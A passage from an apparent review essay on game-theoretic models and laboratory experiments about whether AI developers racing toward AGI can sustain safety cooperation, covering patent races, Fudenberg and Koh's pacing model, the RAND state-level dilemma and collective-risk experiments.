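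The model supports only part of the nearness hypothesis. It shows how a valuable prize and distrust of rivals can make developers reckless, which fits Cowen's picture of leaders who each think AGI would be unsafe in the others' hands. But the model leaves out time, so it treats a finish next year the same as a finish in 30 years. Because the teams choose only once, none of them can see a rival stop and then respond, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

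### How hard rivals push as the finish approaches

In the 1980s, economists studying competition for patents began to model how such races unfold over time. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), an early version without uncertainty, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, because the other firm gives up once it is far enough behind. Uncertainty changes this, because a follower always has some chance of catching up. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows.

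Vickers (1985), in the thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, calculated how much effort two firms would choose in a race to complete three stages of research, where the first to finish wins a prize. More effort makes a firm more likely to complete its current stage soon, but the cost rises with the square of the effort. When the prize is 100 and the firms are level, each chooses an effort of about 30 with three stages left, 36 with two left and 67 with one left.

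If the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's effort is 38 and the follower's is 25, and the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. If the follower then catches up, both firms raise their effort to 67. But if the follower has three stages left when the leader has one, the leader's effort is only 17 and the follower's is 7. A leader with two stages left and a rival just behind works harder, at 31, than a leader with one stage left and a rival far behind.

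Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same jump in a two-stage race, where both firms intensify their research when the follower catches up. The evidence from experiments with people is weaker. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), a laboratory test of the Harris and Vickers model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind.

For AI, these results suggest that the nearness of AGI matters most when developers are also close to each other in progress. A developer with a comfortable lead could believe AGI was a year away and still slow down. Anthropic's 2026 safety policy similarly makes its promise to delay depend on having a significant lead. In the patent models, though, the leader slows down because its rival has become less of a threat, not out of caution.

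A firm can also increase its effort without becoming hostile. It may double its research budget near the finish and still keep every promise it has made about sharing security warnings. The patent models add to the worked example by explaining why a promise to hold back development would come under the most strain late in a close race, because that is when each firm's best strategy is to put in the most effort.

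### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races that end soon with races that end late. Two developers need W rounds of work to reach what the paper calls AI supremacy in some field. Each round they share a market benefit b, and the first to finish receives a much larger prize B. Safe developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at speed s > 1, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings.

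A developer may always act safely, always act unsafely, or start safely and then copy what the other developer did in the previous round. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more, and record which strategy becomes common.

In the main example, b is 4, B is 10,000 and s is 1.5. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 points per round, far more than the market. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth a hundredth of a point per round and hardly matters. With a 60 percent risk of a setback, unsafe developers take over in the short race, while safe developers and copying developers take over in the long one.

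In the short race, unsafe developers finish s times faster than safe ones but lose their earnings with probability p. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when (1 − p) × s is below 1, which means a risk above 33 percent if s is 1.5. But an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent for the same s. Between 33 and 78 percent, all developers end up unsafe even though they would be better off if everyone were safe.

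Copying a rival does not sustain cooperation in the short race, although retaliation did in the worked example. A copying developer is safe in the first round, which is enough to lose the prize to an unsafe rival. It can retaliate afterwards, but it cannot catch up. Adding more developers makes the problem worse, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones. In the long race, by contrast, developers can be more careful than is best for them as a group when the risk is small.

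This is the closest the older models come to the nearness hypothesis, but "near" here means that the prize is large relative to what developers earn along the way. Halving W has the same effect on the prize per round as doubling B. Ordinary sales therefore favor safety in this model, because they give developers income to lose that does not depend on finishing first. This complicates the contrast with the commercial hypothesis, since a company with a profitable product could be more restrained than one relying entirely on the prospect of AGI, at least if cutting corners would put its revenue at risk.

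The players also know how long the race is and learn by imitation, whereas executives have to guess its length and look ahead. Han and colleagues mention that talk about how close AGI is might change the race, but leave this to later work. Real people also do not follow the model's logic exactly. In an experiment on a similar race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), being behind pushed participants towards unsafe choices.

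### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, models a race between states in which AGI may arrive in any round. The players are meant to represent the United States and China, and the model assumes that governments guide what their companies do. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

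The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c when AGI arrives, representing misuse, loss of control or war. If only one country accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B), and a country gains by doing so only if this advantage is larger than c.

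Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so the advantage is 20. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate first. But if one accelerates, both pay c anyway, so the other does better to accelerate too. Mutual caution and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each country expects the other to do.

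In the version with many rounds, countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress while AGI has not arrived. Write h again for the chance that it arrives in a given round, C for what each earns per round if both are cautious, and F for what a country earns if it alone accelerates. When each country settles on one pace for the whole race, mutual caution is stable if

h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

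If c is 10 and caution yields 1 more per round than acceleration, this holds for h below about 9 percent. So a near prize ends cooperation in this model too, as Abraham and colleagues conclude. If countries can retaliate and h is small enough, they can sustain cooperation as long as mutual caution yields more per round than mutual acceleration.

The same inequality can also imply that nearness favors caution. With c at 30, the term in square brackets is −10, so if accelerating yields 1 more per round, caution is stable only when h is above about 9 percent. While AGI is remote, the extra income tempts each country to accelerate, but as AGI gets closer, the shared cost of disaster outweighs that income. The RAND model can therefore support either the nearness hypothesis or the shared-danger hypothesis, depending on how the first mover's advantage compares with the cost of disaster.

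The payoffs may differ for companies. A state that loses may fear for its security, while a company that loses AGI to a domestic rival still has courts, a government and perhaps a business, so B may be higher. But the assumption that caution earns more in the meantime looks doubtful for companies whose customers switch to the best AI model within weeks. If acceleration earns more along the way and the advantage of coming first exceeds c, a company has no reason in the model to stay cautious unless rivals can punish it. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has only two players, who agree about the risks, and that it keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, although progress probably raises it.

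Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, thinks the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins but misses what happens once it is under way. In Tan's model, each player decides when to deploy AGI, the first to succeed takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Because leader and follower would suffer the same loss from ruin, its size doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Players then deploy even when they expect a loss. Tan shows that this effect disappears if the prize is divided widely enough or if the player who deploys bears a large enough liability of its own.

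The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the rival is about to deploy something equally dangerous. It no longer cancels if a developer could lower the chance of disaster by waiting, because the rival would also wait or would use the time to make its system safer. Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, which makes sense for the last stage of a race but much less sense for companies that are still discussing a joint delay.

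### Does the winner take all?

All these models depend on the winner getting much more than the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that this would happen. They too write mainly about states, and they take the prize to be a decisive advantage. They first argue that a small lead may not be enough. AI might give someone that advantage if they are 15 levels of capability ahead of a rival, but not if they are one level ahead. Large leads are also hard to build if each gain takes more computing power than the last, while followers can copy a leader's methods or train on its model's answers.

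A rival government that was behind and expected to be dominated could also steal the leader's model, sabotage the project or even bomb the data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive before anyone reacted. But they think it would also make the leading developer more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

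Scholars of international relations still disagree about whether a lead in AI would be decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Companies would lose a lead in more ordinary ways, since engineers change jobs and customers can compare models. Doctorow's estimate that Chinese open-weight models are four months behind suggests that the current lead is short. If a company pulled far ahead, its own government might not let it "melt" its rivals' chips, as in the path Altman described to employees. A decisive lead is still possible, but these obstacles make it less certain than the models assume.

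Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the consequence in a payoff table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because domination is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because a developer that races still never does worse than one that holds back. A developer gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 by racing if its rival races. Their case for restraint therefore also depends on their claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

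Doubts about the prize change the worked example much more. Suppose AGI still ends the race, but the winner receives 100 and the loser 80. Rivals who behave alike then expect 90 each, and a lone defector gains only 10 more. Cooperation holds at a hazard rate of 23 percent and fails at 24 percent. If the winner and loser receive the same, the limit returns to 44 percent.

The finish itself may also be less final than the example assumes. If developers go on dealing with each other after AGI arrives, the later loss is 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, whatever the value of h. Removing the prize, the end of the race, or both gives these limits:

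| Do the developers' dealings end when AGI arrives? | Does the winner alone receive 100? | Highest hazard rate at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Between 11% and 12% |
| No | Yes | 32% |
| Yes | No | 44% |
| No | No | No limit |

In the last row, a developer certain that AGI would arrive this period would still lose by defecting, since it would gain 2 and give up 18. A short timeline alone therefore does not end cooperation in this example. The developer must also believe that AGI will either bring a large prize for coming first or end its rivals' ability to retaliate, and the damage to cooperation is greatest if it believes both.

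Even a mistaken belief can end cooperation. Rendall and colleagues argue that states might act rashly in a crisis because they fear a first strike that no rival could carry out. Similarly, a developer that wrongly expected the winner to take everything would defect at 12 percent, although under its true payoffs it could have cooperated at 40 percent.

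## Models in which a shared danger restrains rivals

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race with no finish line, in which two companies earn profits until a disaster ends the profits of both. They ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

### Racing and pacing

Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets a capability threshold at or below which there is no risk. Once the more capable company passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard rate, here the yearly chance of disaster, depends only on how far that company is above the threshold.

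A company with capability A earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but β is smaller than α, so both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a company develops at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level advance along the threshold at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety research catches up. A company that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader decides whether to wait.

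For an illustration, let the hazard be constant above the threshold, with r = 0.10, α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and g = 0.5. Profits then grow at these rates:

| What the two companies do | Growth of a company's profit |
|---|---|
| Both race | 5% a year |
| Both pace | 2.5% a year |
| It races and its rival paces | 7.5% a year |
| It paces and its rival races | 0% |

With a 10 percent discount rate and 2.5 percent yearly growth, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times current yearly profit. Joint racing raises growth to 5 percent but adds a yearly hazard of losing everything. That hazard works like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05 + hazard). The two are equal at a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, which offsets the 2.5 percentage points of growth that racing adds.

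At a hazard of 4 percent, joint racing is worth only 11.1, and both companies would rather pace, but they may still race. A company that is well ahead of a rival that never slows down, for example, does better to race. Staying on the threshold for a year would leave it half a unit less capable and lower all its later profits by about 5 percent, which outweighs the 4 percent chance of disaster it would avoid. A joint slowdown would lower those profits by only 2.5 percent, because the rival's restraint would make up for the other half. A company that is level with such a rival has even less reason to slow down, since the rival would cross the threshold anyway.

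Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which gives three regions in the example:

- Below 2.5 percent, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Threats of retaliation don't help, because a company that races is sure of at least the value of joint racing.
- Between 2.5 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 5 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

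In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, opens with remarks from Davos in January 2026, where Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks fit the middle region, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, so they don't show which situation the companies are in.

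Companies in the middle region don't strictly need a contract, since neither would gain by racing if it expected the other to pace. But each needs a reason to expect that, and the obvious way to get one is to talk. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from talking.

### When the companies do not start level and safe

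Even when pacing is an equilibrium, the companies may start too far above the threshold to adopt it. Two evenly matched companies would pause for up to 1.2 years to let safety research catch up if the hazard is 3 percent, and for up to 3.2 years if it is 4 percent. If safety research needs longer than that, they race forever, because they would give up growth during the pause while still being in danger. Delaying pacing can therefore make it impossible later.

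A large lead also makes the leader less willing to wait. At a hazard of 3 percent, a leader on the threshold will wait for a rival that is up to 1.4 years of full-speed work behind, but will race on if the rival is further back. In the patent models, leaders instead relaxed when their rivals were far behind, because those models rewarded only finishing first. Here a lead earns money every year, and the leader loses all of it by letting the rival catch up.

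This is a problem for Anthropic's policy of delaying only while it has a significant lead, because such a lead makes delay more expensive for a company whose income depends on being ahead. A joint slowdown would avoid the problem for the leader, but the other developers might refuse to stay behind.

### Hidden capabilities

In the analysis so far, each company can see exactly how capable its rival is. In practice, developers have internal models that outsiders know little about. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after the lag. A company can race in secret during the lag and gain a lead that its rival cannot remove by responding later.

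In the example, the longest lag at which companies can sustain pacing rises steeply with the hazard, from about half a year at a hazard of 2.6 percent to 2.9 years at 3 percent and 11 years at 4 percent. Above 5 percent, they can sustain it with any lag. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators embedded in the companies.

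OpenAI's Hugging Face incident casts doubt on the assumption that undeployed models are harmless. If undeployed models are dangerous too, a company that races in secret takes on some of the risk before it earns anything, which should make cheating less attractive than these figures suggest.

### What changes as AGI gets closer

The model has no date for AGI, so nearness can affect the outcome only through the other quantities. Expecting AGI soon could make a company's own progress more valuable (a higher α) and its rival's progress more damaging (a higher β). If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, g also falls, because it measures safety progress relative to full speed. The table changes one or two of these quantities at a time.

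| Change to the example | α | β | g | Lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium | Highest hazard at which always racing is one | Longest lag for pacing at a 4% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% | 11 years |
| Own progress is worth more | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 7% | Pacing fails |
| Rival's progress hurts more | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 14 years |
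| Both | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 4.4 years |
| Safety research is slower | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 7% | 1.8 years |

When only the harm from a rival's progress rises, pacing gets easier. Two companies that race then mostly cancel out each other's gains, so they lose little by slowing down together. But neither company can make a determined rival stop, so racing remains an equilibrium up to the same level of hazard as before.

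A decisive advantage would probably raise both α and β, since the winner would gain largely at the loser's expense. In the fourth row, pacing becomes possible at the same hazard as in the original example, but racing can persist at hazards of up to 7.5 percent, and the companies can tolerate much less secrecy. A near and valuable AGI might therefore leave cooperation possible but make it depend more on trust and inspection.

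Nearness can also raise the annual hazard. Suppose a leader sees a 10 percent chance of disaster over the whole period of racing. Spread over five years, that is about 2.1 percent a year, which is too low for pacing in the original example, but over three years it is 3.5 percent, which is high enough. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet 2026), the economist Jason Furman predicts that being first will matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue will be a shared problem. If so, nearness would raise the hazard more than the value of a lead, which would favour restraint.

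A higher hazard doesn't always restrain developers. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped, for instance because existing models remain dangerous. Stopping then only keeps the danger from growing. Suppose another unit of capability would raise profits by 10 percent and the permanent hazard by 2 percentage points, with r still 0.10. If the hazard is already 5 percent, the added danger costs the company 0.02/0.15, or about 13 percent of its value, so it stops. If the hazard is already 20 percent, the added danger costs it only 0.02/0.30, or about 7 percent, so it continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". A leader who thought disaster was likely whatever his company did might therefore race harder than one who was moderately worried.

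### Why models disagree about openness

Openness helps companies cooperate in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but it usually makes the race more dangerous in a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. One reason for the difference is that a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model learns whether its rival has sped up and can respond, which deters cheating. In the other model, a team learns only how capable its rivals are, and nobody can punish a leader that cuts its precautions after learning this.

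Their result also depends on how reliably the best team wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) reworks the model so that a team with a slightly better score is only somewhat more likely to win. Teams that learn each other's capabilities and find they are close then compete harder, while those that find they are far apart relax and spend more on safety. When small leads nearly always decide the race, the first effect is stronger, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is often safer.

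Believing AGI is near can also do harm if developers expect recursive self-improvement to turn a small lead into a decisive one, because comparing capabilities is dangerous in that kind of race. They have less to fear from publishing test results if they expect progress to stay noisy, with customers and researchers moving between companies.

Even openness about whether a company has stopped can backfire when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that its rival may never stop. They can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news of a stop helps a company that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because each company loses little by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped.

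In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average, taken here to be a year. Suppose each company sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes less than seven months to arrive on average, a company does better by stopping first. If it takes more than about 2.3 years, the companies can stop together. Between those limits, neither way of cooperating works and they race until the disaster. An inspection scheme that shortens the delay only to this middle range could be worse than none, although this happens only when the companies' trust in each other falls within a certain range.

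These results suggest that inspectors should report quickly on whether companies are keeping to an agreed pace, and say less about who is ahead. These two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because a company that knows where its rival started and how fast it has moved since can work out roughly where that rival is now.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, take a more general approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps investing an acceptable amount in responsible development. Companies that do so can still compete in other ways.

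In their framework a company expects its rival to cooperate with probability p. It receives a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only its rival does and d if neither does. It should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five things make this more likely, and the approach of AGI affects each of them:

- High trust, meaning a high p. Nearness probably lowers it, because the companies have less time to build a record of keeping promises.
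- Shared upside, a high a. Nearness raises it if companies expect to share the benefits of safe AGI, but not if they expect one winner to keep them.
- Low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. Nearness weakens this condition, since a company that waits alone may never catch up.
- Low advantage, meaning a low c. Nearness weakens this too if a short burst of cheating could produce a lasting lead.
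- Shared downside, a low d. Nearness strengthens it if the companies come to see mutual racing as a danger to themselves.

Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival both cooperate, 0 if only the company cooperates, 2 if only the company cheats, and 1 if both cheat. The company then needs to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival will cooperate before it does the same. If fear of disaster lowers the payoff when both cheat to 0.5, 33 percent is enough. But if the payoff from cheating alone also rises to 2.8, the company needs to be 71 percent sure. If that payoff rises above 3, with the others unchanged, no amount of trust is enough. Greater fear can therefore come with less cooperation if the temptation to cheat grows faster.

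Askell and colleagues also warn that rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game played once, and that courts and regulators might respond too slowly. This is close to the last-round argument for the nearness hypothesis, but it depends on the speed of progress rather than on there being a final winner. Askell and colleagues think the race may have no definite endpoint, and point out that companies would still feel pressure to hurry if being ahead were profitable enough.

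### More companies, different fears

Cooperation is harder with more than two companies, mainly because one holdout can spoil it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most capable company alone determines the danger, so every company that might take the lead has to keep to the pace. If a company has five rivals and is 90 percent sure of each, independently of the others, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five will do so. Larger groups do not always fail, however. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on how far companies develop in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for larger groups, provided that everyone sees at once when a company stops. That condition is hard to meet in a group that includes Chinese developers.

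Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more pessimistic about large markets. Above a critical market size, the firms in their model race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Mergers and ways for firms to commit to restraint can help in some circumstances.

The companies must also roughly agree about the danger. If one puts the hazard at 4 percent and the other at 1 percent, the second will race in the original example, and the first can't stop it. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a cautious company expects a less cautious one not to return its cooperation. AI company leaders may differ widely in their estimates. According to the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Altman has called it "not zero"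 and Hassabis "probably non-negligible".

In the post's simple model, one side wins, and either side would hold back if it expected the other to, provided that the chance of disaster is high enough. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough. Two leaders who agreed on the probability of disaster could therefore disagree about whether to race because one valued winning more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster costs a company only its future profits. They acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

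The most damaging disagreement may be over whose AI is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies face the same hazard whoever is ahead, but the leaders Cowen describes each trust only their own company. Suppose each company in the example thinks the hazard would be 1 percent a year if it led and 6 percent if its rival led. If the danger depends only on which company is more capable, a company that starts racing first expects to stay ahead and face only the 1 percent hazard. It values racing at 1/0.06, or 16.7, and pacing at 13.3. Its rival makes the same calculation, so both race, although each thinks the other's AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown.

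In these models, fear of AI restrains a company only if the company fears its own AI. A company that trusts its own AI might still hold back if it expected its rival to retaliate by rushing out an unsafe system, which could do damage even if it came second. Joint testing could also weaken a company's confidence in its own AI, since a rival has a strong incentive to look for faults that the company's staff have missed.

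## Experiments on deadlines, races and shared risks

Game theorists assume that players work out the consequences of each move and choose accordingly, which real people often don't do. Economists therefore pay volunteers to play similar games, changing one feature at a time, such as how long a game lasts or how close the finish is.

### A known end and an open future

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, players knew that a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds.

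Once the players had some practice, they cooperated about 9 percent of the time in one-round games, 27 percent when the chance of another round was one half, and 37 percent when it was three quarters. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the three kinds of game have hazard rates of 100, 50 and 25 percent.

Players cooperated even less when they knew in advance which round would be the last. In games with an expected length of four rounds, 46 percent of players cooperated in the first round when a die determined the end, compared with 35 percent when they knew the end in advance. By the fourth round, cooperation had fallen to 35 percent with the die and 11 percent with a known end.

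Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs. In both, a lone defector earned 100 points and the other player 10. In the first set, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. In the second, they earned 75 and 45. Using the method in the worked example, cooperation can be an equilibrium at hazard rates of up to 46 percent with the first set and 55 percent with the second. At a hazard rate of 50 percent, between these two thresholds, both players cooperated 3 percent of the time with the first set and 19 percent with the second. So people responded to the threshold, but most pairs failed to cooperate even when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

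Developers are closer to the players with the die, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A chief executive who became certain that it would arrive next spring would be closer to the players with a fixed end. But these games offered no prize at the end, so they test only how the fear of a last round affects cooperation.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) tested whether players cooperate more in longer games because the extra rounds make cooperation worth more while the risk of trying it stays the same. Players may also cooperate more because they find it hard to reason backwards from a distant last round. Students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, and always knew which round would be the last. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In a hard version, a lone defector earned 87 and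 the other player 5, while in an easy version they earned 63 and 22.

Suppose each player can either cooperate until someone defects or defect throughout. These payoffs determine how sure a player must be that the other will choose the first strategy for it to be the better choice. The table compares this threshold with what players did in the later games.

| Version | Confidence needed to try cooperating | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in the last round |
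|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, four rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Hard, eight rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle versions require the same confidence, although one is twice as long as the other. Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in first-round cooperation between them. A shorter future therefore does not necessarily reduce cooperation if cheating also becomes less rewarding and less harmful to its victim. AI companies might get the same effect from agreements they can leave quickly when a rival cheats.

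Even with practice, people tended to stop cooperating before the last round. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation fell sharply after about six rounds in early games and after four or five in later ones. *Resilient Cooperators Stabilize Long-run Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection typically came earlier and earlier for several days, until persistent cooperators stabilised play.

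Beliefs about the other player also affect cooperation in games with a known end. In a 1993 experiment that Embrey and colleagues review, Andreoni and Miller varied the chance that a participant was facing a computer programmed to cooperate first and then copy the participant's last move. People cooperated most when that chance was 50 percent, which is consistent with Askell and colleagues' emphasis on trust.

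### Close to the finish

Patent-race experiments end with a prize for the winner. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants. In each round, a player invested nothing, a little or a lot, and the first to collect 16 points won a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars. When both players invested, each also learned from the other and gained an extra point.

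Some races started at zero points and others halfway to the finish. Some pairs started level, while in others one player had a lead of two or four points. In the underlying theory, only the gap between the players affects how much they invest, and the distance to the finish makes no difference. Average investment per round, on a scale from 0 to 2, was as follows:

| Player's position in that round | Long races | Short races |
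|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |

Tied players invested about twice as much as those who were behind, whereas starting closer to the finish raised average investment by only 13 percent. Even this effect is uncertain, because the difference in overall investment was significant only in sessions that began with the short races. Zizzo also found that tied players invested more near the end, but thought this might reflect a general tendency to invest more as a race progresses.

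These results support the idea that having a close rival matters more than being near the finish, but they measure only effort. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (Silipo, 2005) let rivals choose whether to do their research together. In its model, firms that start level cooperate at first, then break their agreement in the last stage if they expect to compete seriously in the market afterwards. If they expect to collude there, they cooperate until the invention is made. A firm more than one step ahead never cooperates.

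An experiment with 86 races supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory suggests. It comes closest to a direct test of the nearness hypothesis, since agreements broke down as the finish approached. But in the model they break down for commercial reasons, so two AI companies might stop cooperating shortly before AGI simply because they expected to sell it to the same customers.

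### Sharing with a rival

Testing the commercial hypothesis requires a setting in which nobody is approaching a decisive finish. *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026) comes close to this. Two players take turns, and the active player has a 90 percent chance of getting a new idea, which they can share to keep the game going or conceal to end it with an advantage. Every idea raises a player's payoff, and so does knowing more than the rival.

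In an earlier experiment with this game, Ganglmair and colleagues found that people shared less when competition was stronger, with more of the payoff coming from being ahead. So commercial rivalry can discourage openness without any belief in AGI. It can also increase effort. In laboratory experiments by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), reported in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, stronger market competition raised research spending by firms that were level with their rivals and lowered it for firms that were behind.

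Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment, with 118 students, varied the first player's lead. Among first players with three ideas, 95 percent shared when the rival had two, but only 64 percent did when the rival had none. About 80 percent shared whether they were ahead by one idea or by two. Once sharing had begun, the size of the original lead had no detectable effect on whether it continued.

For AI, this suggests that a leading company will be most reluctant when it has to start sharing research, and that a programme has a better chance if it begins while the companies are level. It does not show that such a programme would survive if one company later pulled ahead, because the first player in the experiment handed over its whole initial stock of ideas at once, which largely removed the lead. First players who rated the rival's chance of sharing next 10 percentage points higher were about 5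 points more likely to share, although Ganglmair and Holcomb did not assign these expectations at random.

### A disaster that hits everyone

To study shared danger, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each person in groups of six €40 and asked the groups to prevent a simulated climate disaster. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes these rules.

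A player who contributed a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached its target. If nobody contributed, a player would keep an average of €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. The groups facing a 90 percent risk therefore had a strong reason to reach the target, yet only about half did. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* adds that higher risk raised contributions, but that most groups missed the target by a small margin and so got no protection despite contributing most of the money needed.

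The groups in that experiment knew the target. Barrett and Dannenberg later ran an experiment that varied how precisely people knew it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes this experiment in detail. Groups of ten bought chips, some at €0.10 and some at €1, and every chip returned €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. The required number was either exactly 150 or a number drawn at random from a range around 150.

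A player who buys one fewer €1 chip saves €0.95 after the lost return. If the requirement may be anything from 100 to 200, and the group's total is inside that range, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point, which costs the player an expected €0.15. Each player therefore gains by holding back. If the range is only 145 to 155, the expected cost rises to about €1.50, and a player loses by holding back.

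| Number of chips required | Expected cost of buying one fewer | Saving | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
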